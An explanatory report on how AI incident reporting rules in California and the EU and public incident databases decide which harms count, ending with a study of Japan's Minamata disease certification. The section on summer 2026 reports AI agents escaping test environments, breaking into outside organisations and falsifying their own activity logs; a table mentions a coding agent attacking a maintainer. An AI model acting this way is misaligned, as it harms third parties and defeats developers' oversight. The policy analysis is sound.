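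The choice of which harms count matters outside California because New York and Illinois have modelled similar frameworks on SB 53. Newsom's office says the state designed the law to be updated, but the statute's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not which harms count.

### Ten incidents through eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested thresholds on documented incidents. They borrowed from public health, finance and nuclear safety as well as AI law to design a procedure for deciding when an AI incident deserves an international response. Then they walked ten incidents through it, varying the facts to see when the outcome changed. The procedure has eight criteria:

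1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. Some events go straight to escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. These are help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control.
4. If the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period, assessors treat them as one case.
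5. The harm is of a recognised kind and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity.
6. Containing the incident requires countries to work together.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

Each incident gets one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means the case needs no international response.

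| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Went straight to escalation |
| Thousands of users made sexual deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe once assessors pooled the images |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with about 35,000 email addresses | Alert | A near miss that could have been much worse |
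| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe once assessors pooled the cases |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Short of the threshold for escalation |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
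| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written propaganda | Escalate | A linked, cross-border pattern with lasting effects |
| A Russian network seeded the training data of chatbots with propaganda | Escalate | A linked, cross-border pattern with lasting effects |

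The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was easy to identify. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were escalated only because criterion 4 let the assessors combine many small cases.

It is less clear how those two cases then passed the severity test. Gomez and colleagues write that the pooled cases met it, but also that neither reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores together. Its descriptions do not cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. The assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement that the harm was severe, which is reasonable, but a different team could reach the opposite conclusion.

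The scale also does not account for who the victim is. A chatbot that encourages a delusion poses a different risk to a user who already has psychosis, and a sexual deepfake of a child is legally distinct from one of an adult. Some developers already estimate users' ages and flag signs of mental illness, but Gomez and colleagues point out that severity assessments do not use this information.

The study used ten hand-picked incidents, so it cannot show how often a rule misses harm, and it tested the team's own procedure rather than any law. Its conclusions about the EU and California come from reading the rules as they stood in April 2026. From that reading, the study identified four design patterns that cause harms to go unreported.

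Some incidents fall below the thresholds because harm has not been confirmed. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights but not what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues find that, of all the triggers in the AI Act and SB 53, only California's deception category applies without confirmed harm, though the EU's fundamental rights category is a partial exception. They quote SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which counts a theft of weights if it leads to property damage. The reporting duty is narrower and requires death or bodily injury.

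Another pattern is assessing incidents one at a time, as California does with its "single incident" wording. The third is setting legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice. Before a developer can report a breach of fundamental rights, it has to work out which EU obligations apply, what would breach each of them and which signs of a breach would appear in its own data. The Commission's draft addresses this problem for health, where a hospital stay is easy to recognise, but not for rights. California's figures are easy to test but exclude a wide range of harms that fall below them, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

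The last pattern, "discrete-event architecture applied to standing conditions", is the hardest to repair. A standing condition is a continuous, low-level harm across a large population. It has no start date or end, so a rule written for events does not apply to it.

### Grok's deepfakes

At the peak, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, some of them of minors, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite from the research group AI Forensics. The users were not acting together, so there was no single perpetrator to investigate. Gomez and colleagues rate one such image at severity 2 or 3 and the whole pattern of millions of images at 4 or 5.

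Pooling the images makes the pattern visible, but under a rule based on scale, each victim counts only if enough other people have suffered too. A woman whose colleague made one fake image of her has the same injury whether he was the only person to do it that month or one of thousands. SB 53 would not count her in either case. Although xAI was one of the two companies that LawAI could identify as frontier developers, the images caused no bodily injury and fit none of the law's four categories.

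The EU responded to this kind of harm with a prohibition instead of a reporting duty. It used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban on "nudification" systems to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and has no minimum number of victims. In the recitals, lawmakers describe the material as sexual violence and mention its "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms", which were hard to capture on the severity scale.

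For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and it excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. A fake picture of a woman in her underwear, sent to everyone at her workplace, might therefore be lawful under this provision, though she could still use whatever remedies national law gives her.

### Psychological harm among chatbot users

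In its October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues merge the first two categories when they cite OpenAI for the claim that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

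ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The two groups may overlap, so their totals can't simply be added. OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement can change such low percentages considerably.

The figures count warning signs in conversations. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many of these people would have been in crisis without it, and some may have been better off for having something to talk to. But the figures give an idea of how many people could be seriously harmed by a chatbot's reply, and how few of them any reporting rule would cover. A suicide or a hospital stay may be reportable under the EU's code of practice, but a user who spends a year increasingly isolated and deluded,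 and never sees a doctor, will probably not appear in any report.

Other chatbots may pose similar problems. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential for "disempowerment", meaning that the model could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Users in many countries experience the harm all the time, so it always meets the cross-border criterion in the trial procedure. If officials treated that as a trigger, they would get constant alerts and learn to ignore them, but if they didn't, they would never be alerted to the harm. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators watch for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, much as banks do with fraud losses.

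### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta soon made similar disclosures. An Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that materializes, and the break-in involved none of these.

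The deception category, which requires no victim, is a closer call. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The statute exempts evaluations designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, so the exemption probably would not apply. However, the behaviour must also show a materially higher *catastrophic* risk, which the statute defines using the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

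The state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to require a report of every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a fair description of a narrow law, and ordinary break-ins have their own reporting rules. But this intruder was a developer's own product acting outside its control, and loss of control is one of the dangers the legislature cited as a reason for passing the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter 2024 bill would have covered the incident if Newsom had not vetoed it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

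*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without requiring an injury or a minimum loss. It would not help chatbot users in distress, or the defrauded pensioners unless the agent also broke into somebody's systems.

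The EU's code of practice fits the break-ins better, because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. But the AI Act may not cover models under test. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

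However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* (HealthManagement.org). The companies could answer that they had planned simulations, not real-world tests. Article 55 may be more useful to the Commission because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the inquiry, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

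As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that proceedings could open in December or January, and that a fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, a provider would not have to report to the EU when a model under test breaks into an outside organisation, however much damage it does.

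## How close must the link to the AI system be before a harm is recorded?

A death caused by an AI system can go unrecorded because nobody connects it with the system. The European Commission and the editors of the AI Incident Database test that connection in nearly the same way, by asking whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. Under EU law, the company that supplied the system answers first, using whatever it knows. The database's editors answer from news articles and court filings, and an allegation is enough.

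### The Commission's but-for test

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link or, after a death, a suspicion of one. The European Commission's draft guidance applies the but-for test to the harm "in its concrete form". Under that wording, a patient who dies in March instead of the following winter has probably suffered a harm that counts, even if the illness would have been fatal anyway.

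The draft is unclear about how probable the link must be, because one sentence uses two standards, "reasonably likely" and "more probable", that can lead to different results. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls, a high-risk use under the Act, wrongly marks strokes as non-urgent. Of every 100 callers affected, 40 would have become disabled even with a fast ambulance, and the delay raises the number to 70. The delay therefore disabled 30 of those 70 people, or 43%, so for any one of them the stroke alone is the more probable explanation. The provider would not have to report any of these cases if the standard is "more probable", but may have to report all 70 if "reasonably likely" is enough.

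Indirect causes count too, even when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. In the Commission's examples, one doctor relies on a wrong scan analysis, another misses an illness because software rated the patient low-risk, a lender refuses a loan because of a faulty credit score, and an employer never sees well-qualified candidates because software discarded them for their gender or ethnicity. But only the recruitment example would clearly lead to a report under Article 73. Injuries from scan software usually fall under medical device law, and one refused loan is too small a breach of rights to report.

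But-for tests also fail when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. If a bank refuses anyone who fails either of two credit checks, and both checks wrongly fail the same applicant, neither error counts as a but-for cause, because the other alone would have led to the refusal.

It is also unclear what must start the causal chain. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. Read literally, this would exclude a system that harms people by working as designed, whereas the OECD definition covers harm from any use of a system. But the Commission's own examples suggest that harm from a system's design also counts. One is a credit model that uses postcode as an input, which is a design choice rather than a deviation. A provider could therefore cite the description to avoid reporting such a harm, and a regulator could dispute this by citing the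 example.

The Commission would not count harm caused by users' unexpected misuse or errors, but it would count harm from the intended use of a system and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Harm would count if an emergency dispatcher followed a wrong ranking, because dispatchers are supposed to use the ranking, but probably not if the dispatcher typed in the wrong address. This is a sensible limit for a law about products, since no provider can prevent every mistake its customers make. It is harder to classify harm when a dispatcher trusts the software despite a warning in the manual that it handles strokes badly. People often trust automated tools too much, so a provider should arguably foresee this, but the provider also has a motive to call the error unexpected. The OECD's reporting form avoids this problem because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, it lists overreliance,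 intentional misuse and human error as types of cause for the reporter to record.

### What the provider can see

The provider makes the first judgement about causation, often without most of the evidence. In the stroke example, the software company knows from its logs that the system ranked a call as non-urgent, the ambulance service knows when the crew arrived, and the hospital knows that the patient cannot walk. Nobody has all three facts unless someone asks for them. Sidhu and colleagues write more generally that signs of an incident are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the developers who build on a model.

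Automated monitoring helps with only some kinds of harm. Providers run classifiers that screen a system's inputs and outputs for harmful content, and they review stored logs for failures the live filters missed. These tools can catch a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon, but they are much less likely to catch a wrong "non-urgent" rating, which looks the same in a log as a correct one. Fuller logs would make causes easier to trace, but they would also hold more personal data, which research on de-anonymisation shows attackers can sometimes recover even after a company disguises it.

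In practice, the provider often depends on the deployer, the organisation using the system, to report incidents. Under the Commission's draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours. But identifying one involves a judgement about its cause. At the ambulance service, the 24 hours begin only once someone suspects that the software, rather than traffic or a shortage of crews, delayed an ambulance.

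Neither company has much reason to look hard for a link. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that, without laws and reporting standards, developers and deployers gain little by publicly acknowledging harm and expose themselves to legal and financial risk. Article 73 makes reporting mandatory, but the same companies still make the first judgement about whether a link exists.

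The Commission has tried to make reporting under uncertainty easier. On its draft form, companies initially give only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the root cause to the final report. According to act legal, the Commission has also made clear that submitting the separate form for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing. These measures only help companies that already know about an injury and suspect their system caused it.

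### The banks' objections

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, brokers and investors, rejected the Commission's examples of indirect causation. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) argues that combining "likely to be causal" with "indirect causality" is confusing when the draft contains no quantitative criteria.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up likelihood, which is how sure the provider is of the link, with indirectness, which is how many steps lie between the system and the harm. A link can be indirect but certain, as when a bank's records show that it refused a loan because of a wrong score, or direct but doubtful, as when it is unclear whether a factory robot struck the worker lying next to it.

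AFME is right that the draft doesn't explain where indirect effects stop. Suppose the refused applicant then loses a flat and becomes depressed. If there is a 60% chance that the refusal cost them the flat, and a 50% chance that losing the flat caused the depression, the chance that the score caused the depression is 30%. Each step is at least as likely as not, but the whole chain is less likely than not, and the Commission has not explained whether a provider should assess each step or the whole chain. A numerical threshold would not help much, because the provider would have to guess the percentages. A rule about steps would be easier to apply, for instance that a provider must follow the effects as far as the first decision about a person. That rule would exclude the depression and probably the loss of the flat.

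AFME's own examples suggest that banks can recognise indirect causes without numbers. It gave the Commission two further cases to clarify what is reportable. In one, an update to a general-purpose model introduces a bias, and a recruitment system built on the model starts rejecting candidates from a particular group. In the other, a faulty data feed leaves credit software with incomplete information about clients from one area, so it repeatedly misjudges them. In both cases, the problem starts outside the system that scores people. AFME objected that the cases overlap with other laws, employment law in the first and data protection law in the second. It also argued more generally that reports about fundamental rights would duplicate those that data protection law requires. That is doubtful for the recruitment case, because the duty to notify under EU data protection law covers security breaches,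 and a biased update is not one.

Another of AFME's objections also concerns evidence about causes. Repairing a system usually means changing it, so AFME wants the Commission to restrict only changes that could "significantly" affect a later investigation. The existing rule is less strict than this suggests, since a provider may change the system as soon as it has told the authority. The rule also protects the best evidence, because an investigator needs to run a rejected loan application through the old version to find out whether the applicant would have got the loan without the error.

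The stronger objection is that the draft can make deployers responsible for investigating an incident. If a provider does not answer within 24 hours, its obligations transfer to the deployer. A bank that bought its credit software cannot look inside the model, so it could do little more than report that something seems wrong. AFME asked for further guidance on when this transfer happens.

### What an allegation is enough for

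Editors of public databases have much more freedom to record a harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the specific harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the AI system. An AI system is "implicated" if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the only or main cause. Editors don't investigate whether a source is correct, but at least one source must support the essential facts, and the entry's wording must reflect any doubt.

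The test still excludes many cases. If a company collects employees' data for an AI project and leaks it through lax access controls, the leak is outside the database's scope because the AI did not cause it. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually counts as an "issue" rather than an "incident".

Unlike the Commission, the editors include misuse and users' mistakes. A voice-cloning scam counts even if the software worked as its developer intended. A lawyer's court filing that cites cases a chatbot made up also counts, although the lawyer should have checked them.

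Statistical evidence also counts differently in the database and under Article 73. Atherton and McGregor classify a source as an issue if it shows only a statistical disparity and identifies no particular events. Suppose a study finds that a type of credit model rejects too many applicants from minority neighbourhoods but traces no individual decisions. The editors would file it as an issue, whereas under Article 73 a pattern on that scale makes a breach of rights reportable. But a single rejection can become an incident in the database if the applicant persuades a journalist that the software was biased, while the provider would have nothing to report under Article 73.

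The OECD's definition is stricter, but its monitor relies on unverified news articles, so the evidence for an entry may still be weak. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would back some entries with findings of fact.

The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, includes events that only potentially cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The definition doesn't specify what part the AI system must play in the event. It does require the event to be sudden and to become public, which can exclude people whose injuries developed slowly or in private.

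### Confidence labels

A provider under Article 73 either files a report or does not, but a database editor can publish an entry and mark it as uncertain. Editors of the AI Incident Database add a word such as "allegedly" to the title when a claim comes from a pending lawsuit, and they keep it if the parties settle without an admission. When a regulator or court formally finds a violation, editors state it as fact. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the entry.

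Some classification schemes let annotators record uncertainty. One scheme for technical causes, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, has annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential". In one group of 100 incidents on the AI Incident Database's site, annotators recorded that 41 had caused harm and 15 were near misses. They marked the other 44 "unclear/unknown", which left open even whether harm had occurred.

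The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the software summarises the reports on an incident, rates the severity of each type of harm, and gives a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information. A case with little documentation can therefore stay in the data with a low confidence rating.

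The tracker also separates harms by how closely they are connected to the incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a June 2026 version that gave each incident three severity ratings for each of ten types of harm. The *direct* rating is for harm that results immediately from the incident, the *indirect* rating is for secondary effects, and the *inferred* rating is for harm that the reports imply.

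Giudici and colleagues gave each type of harm a score that rises as more of its ratings fall near the top of the scale. Financial harm ranked fourth of the ten types on direct ratings but first on inferred ratings. In 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents, the direct rating for financial harm was "negligible", the tracker's second-lowest rating. Someone who counted only direct harm would probably miss many people who lost money. But the inferred ratings come from a language model's interpretation of what articles imply, and nobody has checked whether the money was lost.

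Human readers would also find the matter hard to settle. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, which statisticians usually call "fair". Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but the experts disagreed despite reading the same reports with the same instructions.

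### Whose harms get in

The June 2026 version of the tracker assigned each incident to one of seven domains, with very uneven results.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
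| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

One reason malicious actors lead the table is that their victims can often see the AI's part in the harm. A politician who finds a fake video of themselves knows that someone made it with software, but a person whose rent application fails may not know that software scored it. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

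The numbers at the bottom of the table are small partly because the tracker rates one incident at a time. As MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* acknowledges, it does not capture harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. Human-computer interaction includes overreliance on chatbots, which may go unrecorded because it usually happens in private. The table therefore doesn't show that scammers do 24 times as much damage as AI's effects on work and the environment.

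Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the definition. A fatal driverless car crash in the United States passes these filters easily. As an example of a harm that doesn't, they give a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

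Most submissions to the AI Incident Database also come from a small group. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send articles they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what they read.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

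The number of recorded harms depends on how much people use a system, how often it harms them, and what share of those harms gets recorded. Suppose people use a system 10 million times in a year, it harms someone once in every 10,000 uses, and 2% of those harms reach a database. The system has harmed 1,000 people and the database gains 20 entries. The next year people use it 30 million times, engineers halve the rate of harm, and growing press interest raises the recorded share to 4%. The system now harms 1,500 people and the database gains 60 entries, three times as many as the year before, even though each use is half as likely to harm someone.

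The databases' methods also affect the totals. In mid-2026 the OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database 1,460. Part of the gap arises because the OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count a follow-up article published a month later as a second incident. It also includes general articles about a trend. Comparisons between companies are unreliable too. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company may have a high count because it sells many products, and that one can infer little about safety from a count without knowing how much people use the system.

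In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading a count of entries can be. They searched the OECD's monitor for relevant US cases and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations where US users sought support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Most of these conversations presumably did not end in an injury, so the estimates are not counts of missing database entries. The share of support conversations with a harmful reply fell from roughly 60% to 33%, because the total number of support conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million.

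These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's published results on difficult conversations about suicide to every chatbot and every conversation about suicide, which probably makes the harmful share too high. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that chatbots had become safer per conversation while more people were exposed, a 10% probability that both exposure and the risk per conversation had risen, and a 32% probability that the data could not settle the question.

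## How did Japan decide who had Minamata disease?

A compensation scheme, unlike an incident database, has to accept or refuse each applicant. Japanese officials have made that choice since 1969 for people who ate fish contaminated with mercury, and a court overruled one of their refusals as recently as October 2026. People still dispute whom the mercury injured, though nobody now disputes which factories released it or how it reached people.

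### The poisoning

In about 1932 the chemical company Chisso began making acetaldehyde at its plant in the southern Japanese town of Minamata. The process also produced methylmercury, a compound that damages the nervous system, and Chisso discharged it with the plant's wastewater. The mercury built up in fish and shellfish. People who ate a lot of them lost feeling in their hands and feet, and many had trouble with movement, vision, hearing or speech. On 1 May 1956 a doctor at the company's hospital told the local health centre about a cluster of patients with an unexplained disease of the nervous system. Japan dates its official recognition of Minamata disease from that report.

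*2012 (Gyo-Hi) 245*, a 2013 judgment of the Supreme Court of Japan, describes how slowly Chisso and the government responded. In September 1958 Chisso moved its wastewater outlet from Minamata Bay to the mouth of the Minamata River, and from about 1959 people living near the river mouth fell ill too. The plant kept making acetaldehyde until May 1968. The government did not publicly name the plant's wastewater as the cause until that September.

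By then there had been a second outbreak, on the Agano River in Niigata. Doctors announced it in June 1965 and suspected a factory owned by Showa Denko, another chemical company. A government research team blamed the factory in March 1966, but the trade ministry objected and the government delayed its conclusion for two years, according to the Niigata District Court's *Suit to Revoke the Rejection of Minamata Disease Certification Applications* (2026).

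### From one symptom to several

A 1969 law paid victims' medical costs as a stopgap, and a 1973 law replaced it with fuller compensation. Under the 1973 law, a person applies to the governor of their prefecture, who consults a council of experts and then certifies or refuses them. Under a 1973 agreement with patients, Chisso pays each certified patient a lump sum of 16 to 18 million yen, plus a pension and medical costs.

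Neither law defines Minamata disease. The Supreme Court of Japan has since interpreted it as a disease of the nervous system that people get by eating fish and shellfish containing methylmercury. This definition includes the cause, so a doctor must decide what caused the symptoms to diagnose the disease. That is difficult because other conditions, such as diabetes or wear in the neck part of the spine, can numb the hands and feet too.

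In 1971 the Environment Agency, now the Environment Ministry, told governors to certify anyone who was at least as likely to have the disease as not. *A Minamata Verdict and an Administrative Travesty* (Kamata, 2004) describes the same guidance as requiring only one symptom, as long as nothing else explained it and nobody could rule out mercury.

The agency then asked 17 medical specialists to work out when mercury could not be ruled out. On 1 July 1977 it issued new criteria based on their answer. An applicant with a certain degree of exposure to mercury would generally count as having the disease if they had one of four combinations of symptoms:

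- loss of feeling and ataxia, which is poor coordination of movement;
- loss of feeling, suspected ataxia, and either poor balance or a narrowed field of vision in both eyes;
- loss of feeling, a narrowed field of vision in both eyes, and other eye, ear or nose symptoms that point to brain damage;
- loss of feeling, suspected ataxia, and other symptoms that together lead examiners to blame mercury.

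Someone whose only symptom was numb hands and feet could qualify under the 1971 guidance but did not match any of these combinations. The criteria did not forbid governors from certifying such a person after weighing all the evidence, but in practice, failing to match a combination could be enough for a refusal.

In July 1978 the agency also restated its 1971 guidance, now saying that it covered people whom doctors judged to have the disease "with a high probability", which is a stricter test than even odds. The agency presented this as a clarification.

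Kamata reports that by 2004 more than 20,000 people had applied for certification and 2,265 had received it, or about one in nine. The nearly 18,000 others were not all wrongly refused, since some were still waiting and some were presumably ill for other reasons, but their number shows how many people the exact wording of the criteria could affect.

### Waiting for an answer

The woman whose case reached the Supreme Court in 2013 was born near Minamata Bay in 1925 and ate local fish daily until she moved away in 1971. She noticed numbness in her legs in about 1972 and applied for certification in April 1973. The governor of Kumamoto, the prefecture that includes Minamata, refused her five years later. She applied again in September 1978. The governor consulted the council on 21 April 1980, received its advice on 1 May and refused her on 2 May. The national board that reviews such refusals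 rejected her appeal in March 2007. The governor took more than 16 years to refuse her third application. She sued in May 2007 and died in March 2013, almost 40 years after first applying.

Delay can also destroy evidence. The Environment Ministry's *Summary of Decisions* (2026) describes the appeal of a Kawasaki man who left Minamata in 1957. He applied in 2016 and Kumamoto refused him in 2021. The appeals board upheld the refusal in February 2026. By the time doctors examined him, a stroke had left him unable to speak properly, so they could not test his sense of touch. The board relied partly on earlier hospital tests, which had found normal feeling in the limbs that the stroke had not affected.

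The board may well have been right about him, but it also counted against him the fact that nobody in his household was a certified patient. If strict criteria wrongly exclude a mother, this reasoning weakens her son's claim too. The board also gave weight to other indirect signs of exposure. The man had eaten fish every day, but his father worked for a company and nobody in the household fished for a living.

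### Payment without certification

Faced with thousands of refused applicants and a growing number of lawsuits, the government created a second way to get help. In 1992 it began paying medical costs and an allowance to people whom governors had not certified, but who had probably eaten contaminated fish and had lost feeling in their hands and feet. It excluded anyone whose numbness had another clear cause.

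Under a political settlement in December 1995, the polluting companies added a lump sum, which Kamata puts at 2.6 million yen, for people who dropped their legal claims. Five groups of victims accepted. A group of 59 people who had moved from Minamata to the Kansai region, around Osaka, refused and continued their lawsuit.

Applications closed in July 1996 and reopened in October 2005, after the Kansai group won in the Supreme Court. In 2009 parliament passed a special relief law, whose stated aim was to help every victim as far as possible. It offered a lump sum of 2.1 million yen to people who had lost feeling, mainly in the hands and feet or all over the body. People with milder problems, such as cramps, dizziness or ringing in the ears, could have their share of medical bills paid but received no lump sum.

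The 2009 law set several limits:

- **Place and time.** An applicant in Niigata had to have lived in a listed area for a considerable period before the end of 1965. For the area around Minamata, the date was the end of 1968.
- **Birth.** People born near Minamata after November 1969 generally did not qualify.
- **Deadline.** Applications closed on 31 July 2012.

About 48,000 people applied, and in 2014 the government counted about 38,000 of them as qualifying for some form of help. That was many times the number of certified patients, but the lump sums were about an eighth of what a certified patient could receive.

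Holders of the medical cards issued under these schemes can also receive a monthly allowance of up to 23,500 yen, according to TBS NEWS DIG's *Error in the Deadline for Minamata Inheritance Procedures* (2026). Kagoshima, the prefecture south of Kumamoto, had been telling the heirs of dead cardholders that they had two years to claim unpaid medical costs, when they had five. In total, about 1,000 heirs had not received or claimed about 50 million yen.

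The settlement schemes came close to adopting the test that the 1977 criteria had rejected. They paid people who had probably been exposed and had numb hands and feet, even if they had no other symptom, but did not certify them as patients. This got money to old people who could not wait for the courts, and it let the government keep the criteria. It also left recipients with no official answer on whether mercury had made them ill.

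### Is numbness alone enough?

The patients' side argues from how common symptoms are in different places. If numb hands and feet are far more common in fishing villages around Minamata than in similar places without mercury, mercury must explain most of the cases in those villages. A villager with this numbness then probably has Minamata disease, unless there is a clear sign of another cause. The people who sued for certification in Fukuoka described the disease as a pyramid, with a few gravely ill patients at the top and many more at the bottom who have only lost feeling.

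One of them argued more simply that Minamata disease is food poisoning. When guests fall ill after a wedding, health officials count everyone who ate the suspect dish and has even one typical symptom. On this view, anyone who ate contaminated fish and has numb hands and feet is a case.

The government's doctors reply that numbness is a poor guide to whether an individual has the disease. In the official examination, a doctor touches the applicant's skin with a brush and a blunt needle, and the applicant says what they feel. Tiredness, mood or the examiner's skill can change the result. Two neurologists therefore examine each applicant, at least two months apart, and other specialists check the applicant's eyes, ears and joints.

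The government's side relies on an autopsy study of 21 people who had lost feeling mainly in their hands and feet. Only two of them (9.5%) had the pattern of brain damage specific to Minamata disease. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%, but even 30% is well below even odds. The claimants objected that the pathologists had decided for themselves which damage counted as Minamata disease, without data linking the damage to mercury intake. The study can't show that the criteria are too strict if its own definition of the disease is also too narrow.

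The two sides also disagree about dose. In 1990 the World Health Organization (WHO) judged the risk of nerve damage in adults to be low if their hair contained less than 50 parts per million of mercury. The claimants cited a 1993 study by Kinjo and colleagues of 121 certified patients with hair measurements, 57 of whom had between 10 and 50 parts per million. The Fukuoka High Court answered in 2026 that those measurements might not show each patient's highest level. This is a fair criticism, but it also means the government can't use a low reading to prove that a person was safe, since someone measured at 40 parts per million might have had 80 at the peak.

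Doctors also disagree about how long after exposure symptoms can appear. The state holds that they normally appear after about a month, and after about a year at most. The doctors who examined many of the claimants say that symptoms can appear many years later. According to the Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions' *On the Complete Victory in the Second No More Minamata Kinki Suit* (2023), the Japanese Society of Neurology rejected such late onset in an opinion written in 2018 at the ministry's request, during a lawsuit. The federation's doctors had examined the plaintiffs in that lawsuit, so neither opinion came from a disinterested party.

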